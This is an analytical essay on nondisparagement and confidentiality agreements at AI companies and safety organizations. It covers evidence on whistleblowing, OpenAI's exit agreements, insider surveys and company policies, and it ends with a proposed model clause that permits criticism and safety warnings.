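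*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) is somewhat closer to the case of AI because it covers the business press. After states weakened NDAs related to misconduct, companies in those states received more news coverage than similar companies elsewhere, and the tone became more negative. The increase was mostly in articles about legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. Leading AI companies are highly visible, and reporters are eager to hear from their staff. But most of these articles presumably concerned misconduct that the new laws allowed people to discuss, while concerns about an unsafe model may not involve anything illegal.

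### Stock options and whistleblowing

Equity can discourage people from speaking even if no contract threatens to take it away. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied companies accused of misreporting their finances. Ordinary employees at these companies often held stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price and become more valuable as the share price rises. An employee who exposes inflated profits is likely to bring the price down and lose money.

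The sample contained 784 shareholder lawsuits alleging misreporting, filed against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011, according to Columbia Business School (2016). The comparison group was companies in an executive pay database that had not faced such an accusation. During the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in the comparison group, according to a summary by the lawyer Cydney Posner (2016). Posner also reports that, among the accused companies, those with an employee whistleblower had granted options on 1.37% of their shares, and those without one had granted 2.44%.

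Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to keep quiet, but called their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why any employee spoke or stayed silent. Sloan, in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed that the evidence was largely circumstantial, found it "puzzling in several respects", and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. For example, companies that treat their staff well may grant more stock options and also have fewer employees angry enough to report them.

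Theory is also inconclusive. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents an argument that stock should make executives more willing to report fraud, because stopping it early benefits shareholders in the long run. The argument may apply less to an engineer who hopes to sell their stock next year.

A warning that an AI company's model is unsafe could lower the value of the company's equity, just as a warning about false accounting would. So even without OpenAI's exit terms, many of its former staff would have had a reason to avoid damaging the company. A company that drops its nondisparagement clause but pays staff mostly in equity has therefore removed only some of the pressure to stay silent.

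The employees in the study had less to gain from speaking out than some AI employees do now. Posner points out that the SEC's program of large whistleblower awards began in August 2011, at the very end of the study period. But an award requires a securities violation, and an unsafe model does not necessarily involve one.

### How signers describe the effect

Beth Barnes of METR, who signed OpenAI's exit agreement, wrote in a LessWrong comment that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never influenced her decisions. She said that having signed probably had some effect, but mainly because she wanted AI companies to see that she kept her promises and could be trusted with confidential information. She had assumed that the nondisparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

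Barnes thought that many researchers, including herself, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies with anyone beyond a few trusted people. The main reasons she listed were confidentiality agreements, the wish to remain a neutral expert, and the companies' informal power over critics and their colleagues. For example, a company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or it can enforce its confidentiality rules against them more strictly.

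This ranking is plausible, and Barnes is well placed to judge because METR's work depends on access to unreleased models. But that dependence also makes her unusual, since someone who has left the field doesn't need an AI company's cooperation. It had also never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, so the harshest part of the agreement could not have frightened her. A colleague whom OpenAI had warned about losing equity might have considered that risk before talking to a reporter.

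Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a nondisparagement clause even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. His refusal is stronger evidence than a survey answer that the clause mattered a great deal, but it shows only what he expected the clause to do to him. Neel Nanda, by contrast, had little criticism of Anthropic once it released him from his nondisparagement clause.

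Jacob Hilton, another signer, pointed out that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued anyone under the agreement. The agreement's main effect therefore depended on how constrained people felt, which he thought was hard to know. Another commenter thought people could reasonably fear losing money for anything OpenAI disliked, even if it wasn't disparagement, because the company had so much control over when they could sell their equity.

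These accounts are compatible, because a clause is most likely to silence someone who has read it carefully, still holds equity and wants to criticize the company. Such people may be a small minority of signers, but outsiders have more to learn from them than from former employees who have forgotten the agreement's terms.

### OpenAI's former staff after May 2024

OpenAI's release of most former employees from their nondisparagement obligations in late May 2024 provides a rough before-and-after test. If the obligations had been preventing a lot of criticism, criticism should have increased afterward.

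Within two weeks, a group that included eleven current and former OpenAI employees published the open letter on the right to warn, and Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that the company was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. But Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details they gave. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first but later conceded that it had tested an early version in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

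Platformer suggested that the charges might seem thin because other agreements still barred the signers from saying more. This fits Barnes's ranking, since OpenAI had not released anyone from confidentiality. The charges might also have been thin because the signers were mostly worried about the future and had no scandal to reveal.

William Saunders made more specific claims in September 2024, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let hundreds of its engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A company would find it very awkward to sue someone over testimony to Congress, so he may have felt able to speak more because of the setting than because of the release from the clause.

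In April 2025, eleven months after the release, twelve former employees, including Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Todor Markov, asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that the nonprofit should keep control of the company, and described how OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit's role to recruit and reassure staff. Hilton, at least, had been under a nondisparagement agreement until 2024, and signing a brief that accused the company of abandoning its mission would have been risky for him while it was in force. But the case was about OpenAI's structure, so the brief is little evidence of whether former staff were holding back facts about dangerous models.

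Twelve is small compared with the canaries post's rough upper limit of 500 signers, and Kokotajlo never signed the exit agreement. Criticism would have increased even if nobody had been released, because of the departures of Jan Leike and other safety staff and the reporting on the exit agreements. Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, publicly accused the company of neglecting safety on May 17, 2024, six days before it announced the release. There is also no good count of how often former employees criticized OpenAI before May 2024.

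The release therefore seems to have freed a few people to criticize OpenAI openly without leading to many disclosures. This is decent evidence that the nondisparagement clause alone was not hiding a large number of specific safety failures. Such failures could still have existed, because confidentiality agreements would still have covered them.

### Surveys of AI workers

A good survey would ask a representative group of AI employees whether they had a serious concern, whether they raised it and, if not, what stopped them. No survey so far has quite done this.

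The most direct evidence about AI workers concerns silence inside companies. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a study in which workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. The headline figure was 82%, but it depends heavily on whom the researchers asked and whether staying quiet once was enough to count. Confidentiality agreements ordinarily let colleagues on a project discuss it with each other, and an employee can usually question a launch in a meeting without breaking a nondisparagement clause. If fear for their reputations keeps people quiet even there, contracts are not the main cause of this silence. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* similarly describes workplace culture as preventing engineers from acting on the risks they see. The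 researchers plan to test this with a larger survey.

*Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, which draws on interviews by campaigners, similarly reports that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." It would be hard to prove in court that a worse project or a slower promotion was retaliation, and reforming nondisparagement clauses would not prevent it. However, these are selected quotations from a campaign to make companies publish their policies.

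*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy brief, states that anonymous surveys show AI employees fear retaliation, but it gives no figures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains why they might. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at any time, and anyone dismissed would lose valuable future payouts. Its whistleblowing channels also ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

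An anonymous survey by AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, and Coventry University may provide better evidence. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. To screen out impostors, it includes questions that only someone who had worked at such a company should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be available yet. Even a well-run survey will have trouble reaching the most frightened employees, and people with a grievance may be especially keen to take part. Separate questions about confidentiality, nondisparagement, equity and informal retaliation would help, since "fear of consequences" could mean any of them.

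### Why insiders still speak anonymously

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which described debates at the two companies based on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed sources. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

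So neither contracts nor fear had kept these concerns from the public. But speaking anonymously doesn't release anyone from a contract. A source who describes an unreleased model to a reporter has probably broken a confidentiality agreement and is relying on the company not finding out. Outsiders also can't tell from anonymity alone what a source is afraid of. A nondisparagement clause isn't needed to explain the anonymity here, since both companies said in 2024 that they were dropping the clauses from their standard agreements. Confidentiality is a better explanation because much of the article described unreleased models. Sources may also have been protecting their jobs or friendships with the colleagues they described.

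The same article includes some criticism from named people. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote on X in September that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", but he was quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. The people who doubted their executives' judgment stayed anonymous. Employees can apparently say in public that AI is dangerous if their company's leaders are saying it too, so the number of public warnings is a poor measure of how free staff are to disagree.

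Former employees sometimes want anonymity even after a company has released them from nondisparagement agreements. Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 open letter withheld their names. Two of those six had already left OpenAI, so they had no job there to lose, and OpenAI had announced that it was dropping most of its nondisparagement claims. They may have worried about equity, future employers or unwelcome publicity.

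Other industries provide better evidence that NDAs push people toward anonymity. Glassdoor lets reviewers hide their job titles. Sockin and colleagues found that after the three states limited NDAs, reviewers who gave an employer three stars or fewer became about 23% less likely to hide theirs. Earlier research had shown that job seekers find a review less useful if it hides who wrote it. An anonymous warning about an AI model has the same problem. Readers cannot tell whether the source ran the tests or heard about them secondhand, and a company can deny the story without facing an accuser who knows the details. A good reporter can check who the sources are and compare their accounts, but the public has to trust that the reporter did so.

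Some insiders are willing to be named. KSL.com's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that a number of AI employees had publicly quit over safety by September 2026. These resignations show that silence is far from complete, but they provide little evidence about whether people who need the salary or would lose a visa feel able to speak out.

### What silence should tell an outsider

Suppose that 100 people leave an AI company and 30 of them have a serious safety concern. Suppose also that 40% of those 30 would speak publicly if nothing stopped them, and that a nondisparagement clause cuts this to 10%. For simplicity, assume that the other 70 say nothing.

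| | Free to speak | Bound by the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned and speak | 12 | 3 |
| Concerned but silent | 18 | 27 |
| Not concerned, so silent | 70 | 70 |
| Chance that a silent person is concerned | 18/88, or about 20% | 27/97, or about 28% |

Before hearing anything, an outsider should think there is a 30% chance that a given former employee has a serious concern. That person's silence lowers the chance to about 20% if former employees are free to speak, but only to about 28% if they are bound by the clause, so silence under the clause provides almost no reassurance.

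Outsiders make a much larger mistake if they don't know about the clause and estimate how many people are worried from the number who speak. If they hear three critics and believe that 40% of worried people speak up, they will conclude that only seven or eight of the 100 people who left were worried, when the true number is 30. This is another reason why a secret clause does more damage than one everyone knows about.

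The drop from 40% to 10% is hypothetical, and evidence from AI suggests it may be too large. If Barnes is right, most worried people would stay quiet even without the clause, because of confidentiality and informal pressure. If removing the clause raised the share of worried people who speak only from 10% to 15%, an outsider would hear from four or five people instead of three, and the chance that a silent person was worried would still be about 27%. The outsider would learn little from silence whether or not the company used a nondisparagement clause.

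Even one or two more people speaking up could still matter a great deal. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. One insider's testimony helped shape online safety laws in Britain and the European Union, and another's reports to American regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. AIWI chose cases that illustrate the value of speaking up, so most disclosures probably achieve much less. But a clause that silences only one former employee in a hundred could do serious harm if that person is the one who knows about a dangerous model.

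## Whether safety organizations should use these agreements, and on what terms

An organization that claims to protect the public has a particular reason not to silence its critics. The argument goes as follows:

1. The public relies on insiders to learn whether the organization is as safe as it claims.
2. A nondisparagement clause stops insiders from making true criticisms as well as false ones.
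3. Defamation law, trade secret law and ordinary confidentiality agreements already protect the organization's legitimate interests.
4. The clause therefore adds only harm.
5. An organization with a public safety mission should not pay for something that only harms the public.

If all this is right, such an organization should never buy a promise not to criticize it. It could still ask staff to keep secrets and pay departing employees to give up legal claims.

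### Other sources of information

Outsiders have more ways to learn about AI companies than they had in 2024. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and METR publishes reviews of companies' risk reports. Insiders also have biases, and may know only what their team was doing.

But companies write their own frameworks and incident reports, and evaluators see only what the companies let them see. An insider may be the only person who can tell the public that a report left something out. Safety nonprofits get even less outside scrutiny, since these laws don't require them to report anything and few people evaluate them. So the public still relies on insiders, though less than it used to for the largest companies.

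### Paying for silence

Nondisparagement clauses can cover remarks that reveal nothing confidential. Whistleblower Network News quotes Kelsey Piper's example of a former OpenAI employee who could have breached the exit agreement just by telling a friend that the company's latest public research paper was low-quality.

An employer can reply that the clause doesn't wrong the employee, because nobody has to sign, and if she does, she presumably prefers the severance pay to her freedom to speak. This is a good reply, at least if the employer gives her enough time and doesn't threaten anything she has already earned. But it doesn't address the interests of job applicants and donors who would have wanted to hear from her and had no part in the agreement.

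The employer can also pay severance in return for a release of legal claims alone. If it would offer twelve weeks' pay with a nondisparagement clause and nine without, it is paying three weeks' salary to prevent criticism. The director of a safety nonprofit would have to justify that spending to donors.

### Small organizations and the cost of a lawsuit

Suppose a nonprofit with ten staff has a budget of $1.5 million a year, and a former employee falsely writes that its director takes bribes. If a defamation suit would cost $300,000, a fifth of the budget, the nonprofit probably can't afford one. If the employee had signed a nondisparagement clause, the nonprofit could go to an arbitrator and would not have to prove that the accusation was false.

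This is the best practical argument for the clause, but arbitration costs money too. The clause saves money mainly because people are afraid to speak and because the organization doesn't have to prove that what they said is false. It saves just as much when the accusation is true, for example if the director really does take bribes.

A narrower term would give a small organization most of the legitimate benefit. The employee could promise not to make factual claims she knows are false, and both sides could agree to quick arbitration in which the only remedy is a published correction. An honest critic might still have to defend herself in private, so the organization should pay the arbitrator.

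### Colleagues' privacy

A confidentiality agreement can keep a colleague's medical leave, salary or complaint about a manager private. But it would probably not stop someone from writing that a named junior colleague is lazy and stupid, because that reveals no secret. Defamation law would probably not help either, because the statement is only an opinion.

Existing law therefore does not cover every legitimate interest. Saunders wants companies to encourage staff to post about their safety work, but considers it an abuse if, for example, an employee uses this freedom to attack her manager over something unrelated to the systems she is building. A small clause is enough to fill this gap. It could forbid public attacks on the personal qualities of junior colleagues, and leave people free to criticize senior leaders, the organization and its products.

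### Mutual clauses and the leaver's reputation

In a field as small as AI safety, a departing employee may want protection from her old employer's criticism more than the employer wants protection from hers. A mutual nondisparagement clause gives her some protection, although she may find it hard to enforce.

The organization could make the same promise without asking her to make it, perhaps as part of what it gives in exchange for her release of claims. It would give up little, because an employer seldom has a good reason to attack a former employee in public. The promise would need an exception for factual replies to her accusations.

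An exception for mutual clauses is also easy to exploit, because a company can make any clause mutual by promising that two executives won't disparage the employee. OpenAI still had some mutual agreements in late 2025, according to its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI described them as specific cases but did not say how many there were.

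### How far the argument goes

Outsiders can't tell whether an organization is helping to prevent a catastrophe or making one more likely if the people who know have promised to keep quiet. A director might object that even true criticism can do more harm than good, because a scandal could close an organization that is helping. But any organization with a grand mission can say this, including one that is making a catastrophe more likely.

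The argument seems right about criticism of an organization's work, leaders and products, but "never" is too strong for personal attacks on colleagues, and perhaps for some private quarrels. An ordinary company could accept most of it too, but a safety organization has more to lose by ignoring it because it asks the public to trust its reports about danger. As Saunders puts it, "employee praise rings hollow" if employees can offer only praise in public.

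### The Right to Warn letter and its critics

The signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies in June 2024 to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity and similar benefits.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise these concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
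- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise concerns with the public as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signers wanted staff to remain free to go straight to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

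The principle on nondisparagement covers only "risk-related" criticism. In his commentary on the letter, Saunders states it without that limit, so companies could not forbid any criticism. The difference would matter to someone like Sofia Liguori, who left Google DeepMind over military contracts, because Google could argue that her objection was political and unrelated to the technology's risks.

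Saunders also suggests that anonymous reports go simultaneously to every board member, a relevant regulator, and a government body with technical experts, so that no single recipient could bury them. A phone line to one director who can identify the caller would not be enough. The independent body could then announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. This would warn the public without revealing secrets, but people would have to take the body's word for it.

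Some critics of the letter shared its signers' worries about AI. In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a center on machine learning safety at Northwestern University, was disappointed that the signers had written about NDAs instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. He urged them to speak out and accept the consequences, adding that if OpenAI took all their money, "they can write books."

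The signers mentioned all three dangers in only one sentence. They said confidentiality agreements kept them from saying much more about what they had seen. Sarah Wynn-Williams did write a book, and she says Meta is now seeking $50,000 for each breach of her agreement. If only people willing to lose everything speak out, most of what insiders know will go unreported.

Still, Hammond has a point, because OpenAI had already released most former staff from their nondisparagement promises, and people can explain many dangers of AI without revealing secrets. Platformer also complained that the letter lacked detail. The letter would have been more persuasive if it had paired its principles with two or three specific warnings, worded to protect trade secrets.

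Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, disputed the signers' view of the law. According to Whistleblower Network News, Kohn thinks the public policy exceptions that courts recognize in about 45 states, including California, would protect someone who told the authorities about a possible catastrophe, even if the company had broken no law. But a researcher could not be sure that a court would apply such an exception to a new kind of danger, and Kohn did not claim that she could safely go to the press.

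### What the companies now promise

Anthropic has made the clearest public commitment on nondisparagement. In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises that no such term will "impede or discourage" public warnings about safety by job applicants or current and former staff. Any such clause it offers must let the signer raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists.

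Anthropic's commitment combines a safety carve-out with a ban on clauses that forbid people to disclose them. It does not define "safety concerns", so a former employee who wants to criticize the company's lobbying or military work would have to guess whether the carve-out covers her. The words "or discourage" help her on a generous reading, because a vague carve-out also discourages people from speaking. The commitment does not cover confidentiality agreements.

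Anthropic also promises outside reviewers of its risk reports that they may publish what they like, including concerns about how the company treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. Its examples of confidential information include a model's architecture, cost and size. This exception is better than a right to redact anything nonpublic, provided the company treats only information of that kind as confidential.

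Anthropic can change this policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of company documents, lists a text of the policy dated August 14, about five weeks after the July version took effect. A former employee would be safer if the commitment were written into her own contract.

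OpenAI's January 2026 policy mainly covers reporting. Staff can go to any outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone raises an AI safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation.

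The main text of OpenAI's policy lists unauthorized leaks to the media as misconduct. Only the appendix for the European Union discusses when someone may go public. When OpenAI announced the policy, it said its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

AIWI had given OpenAI 13 recommendations on its earlier policy and judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them. It found nothing that clearly made the promise against retaliation legally enforceable, and no way to appeal the outcome. AIWI advises insiders with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally.

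In a survey conducted before the dispute at DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their agreements contained nondisparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. Google chose the answer that its clauses limited only public disclosure. It did not choose the answer for companies with a written policy never to enforce such clauses against safety disclosures. A year later, an executive told staff that Google did not enforce DeepMind's clause against people who had left.

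Perhaps Google was thinking of confidentiality when it answered, or had an unwritten practice. Either way, DeepMind's staff have good reason to want their contracts amended.

Anthropic told the institute that it had no such restrictions. That is hard to take literally, because the question covered confidentiality clauses, and an ordinary one could deter an employee from publishing a failed test.

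The table lists the companies' positions alongside their whistleblowing policy scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Individual items were worth up to 10 points.

| Company | Position on nondisparagement | Average policy score, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Says it does not enforce old clauses against former staff; has dropped the ban after employment from new contracts | 4.9 |
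| OpenAI | No clauses, except in some mutual agreements | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Any clause must allow public safety concerns and must not be secret | 4.7 |
| Meta | Is enforcing a clause from 2017 against a former executive | 2.2 |

Google had the highest score while many of its DeepMind staff had signed a lifetime ban on criticism. The scores mostly depend on how good the reporting channels are, such as whether staff can choose who receives a report. A job applicant could learn little from them about whether she could speak publicly after leaving, and would learn more by asking for the contract.

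Later ratings took more account of conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the best grade for governance and accountability, a B. It called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said that the company's enforcement of a nondisparagement agreement undermined them. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, which is a reason to be wary of any promise that a company can revise on its own.

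Some companies have resisted even publishing their policies. When AIWI campaigned for them to be published, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

### Four remedies and four hard cases

Suppose an organization that uses nondisparagement clauses is considering four changes. It could add an exception for safety concerns, have each clause expire after two years, let signers reveal that the clause exists, or stop using the clauses. Its confidentiality agreements would stay the same.

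| Case | Safety carve-out | Two-year limit | Clause not secret | No clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer posts model weights online | Still forbidden | Still forbidden | Still forbidden | Still forbidden |
| A harassment complainant wants privacy | Little effect | May end the employer's promise not to disparage her | She may mention the clause but need not | She loses the employer's promise if the ban covers both sides |
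| A model is dangerous but lawful | Allows criticism, but not the test results | Allows criticism too late | Shows that silence is not approval | Allows criticism, but not the test results |
| Two founders fall out | Allows only criticism about safety | Gives them time to calm down | Donors can learn that a clause exists | The quarrel can continue in public |

An engineer who posts a model's weights breaks the confidentiality agreement and probably the law, with or without a nondisparagement clause. But if the organization carelessly wrote that "nothing in any agreement" prevents staff from raising safety concerns, the engineer might claim to have posted the weights to prove that the model was dangerous. A two-year limit on confidentiality would also be risky, since old weights can still be hazardous after they lose most of their commercial value. Revealing that thieves have copied the weights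 is very different, because customers and governments may need to know, and the disclosure doesn't give anyone the weights.

The harassment complainant mostly needs her employer to promise to keep her name private and not disparage her, and neither promise should expire after two years. She may also want to promise silence in return for more money. California's rule for many harassment settlements is a reasonable compromise. It lets her keep her identity private but not sign away her right to describe what happened. A reform that frees signers to mention an agreement should let her, but not her employer, disclose that she settled.

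For the lawful but dangerous model, the carve-out and the full ban are equally inadequate. Under either, the researcher can call the company reckless, but she cannot give her best reason, that the model failed a test. She needs an exception to the confidentiality agreement to say that. The time limit is nearly useless here, because a leading company may replace the model several times in two years.

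A feud between founders is the best case for a nondisparagement clause. If two founders of a safety nonprofit each think the other is arrogant and unbearable to work with, a year's silence about it would spare their staff a lot of misery while keeping very little from the public.

But disputes between founders are seldom purely personal. If one founder accuses the other of misleading the board or misusing donations, outsiders need to know. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A clause that treated this as a private dispute would have hidden something important about the company's governance. A clause for founders should therefore be short, mutual, open and limited to personal matters.

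A full ban is simpler than a carve-out because nobody has to decide what counts as safety. A former employee can say that the chief executive is dishonest without first asking a lawyer whether dishonesty is a safety concern. That advantage seems worth the occasional quarrel, particularly if the organization can still agree to a narrow truce after a specific dispute.

### A model clause

The following draft combines a general freedom to criticize with a limited exception to confidentiality. A lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

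> **1. Criticism.** You may criticize us, our leaders and our work, publicly or privately, during and after your employment. **2. Secrets.** You will keep our nonpublic information confidential, except as section 3 allows. You will never publish model weights, source code, training methods, unrepaired security flaws, instructions that could help someone cause serious harm, or private facts about other people. **3. Warnings.** You may confidentially report a public danger or a breach of the law to our board, a public authority or [independent body]. You may tell the public if you reasonably believe the matter is serious, and either that nobody has dealt with it properly after 30 days or that harm is imminent. You will reveal no more than necessary, and nothing section 2 says you will never publish. **4. Openness.** You may tell anyone that this agreement exists and what it forbids. **5. Pay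 and equity.** We will not withhold anything you have earned, cancel it or restrict its sale because you used these rights. **6. Personal disputes.** To settle a dispute, you and we may promise each other in writing not to comment on personal matters for up to one year. That promise cannot cover safety, money, breaches of the law or the treatment of staff. **7. Other agreements.** This agreement replaces any stricter promise you made to us earlier. We cannot change it without your written consent, and it does not limit your legal rights.

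Here is what it would allow Ruth, the invented researcher, and her colleagues to do.

| What someone wants to do | Under the model clause |
|---|---|
| Call the published safety policy weak | Allowed at any time |
| Reveal that an unreleased model failed a safety test | Allowed at once to an authority; allowed to the public if the danger is serious and nobody deals with it within 30 days, or if harm is imminent |
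| Publish the dangerous instructions the model gave in that test | Forbidden, though an authority could see them in confidence |
| Reveal that thieves copied the weights | Same as for the failed test |
| Post the weights | Forbidden |
| Name a colleague who complained of harassment | Forbidden |
| Call a cofounder arrogant | Allowed, unless the two have agreed to a truce of up to a year |
| Accuse a cofounder of misusing donations | Allowed even during a truce, but confidential evidence must go through section 3 |

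The term that lets staff tell the public about confidential matters is the riskiest for an employer, because an employee may know only part of the story and managers may respond by writing less down. The 30 days give the company time to explain the rest to the employee, but some employees will remain unconvinced, including some who are wrong.

A leading AI company might refuse this term for those reasons but could still adopt the rest. Most safety nonprofits have fewer valuable secrets and would lose little by adopting the whole clause, though they might have to ask another nonprofit to act as the independent body. AIWI already runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

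Current and former staff should get the same terms. Section 7 gives those terms to anyone who signs the new agreement, but people who have left may never see that agreement. The organization should send them a signed release without asking for anything in return.

Better wording would not settle every dispute about retaliation. In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had just fired, wrote that OpenAI had explained the firing only orally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Huo, OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI's policy already prohibited retaliation, but the policy didn't help outsiders judge who was right.

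An employer could promise that if it dismisses someone for mishandling information, it will give them a confidential written statement of what the information was, when they mishandled it and which rule they broke. The employee's lawyer could then ask whether colleagues who had shared similar information had kept their jobs.
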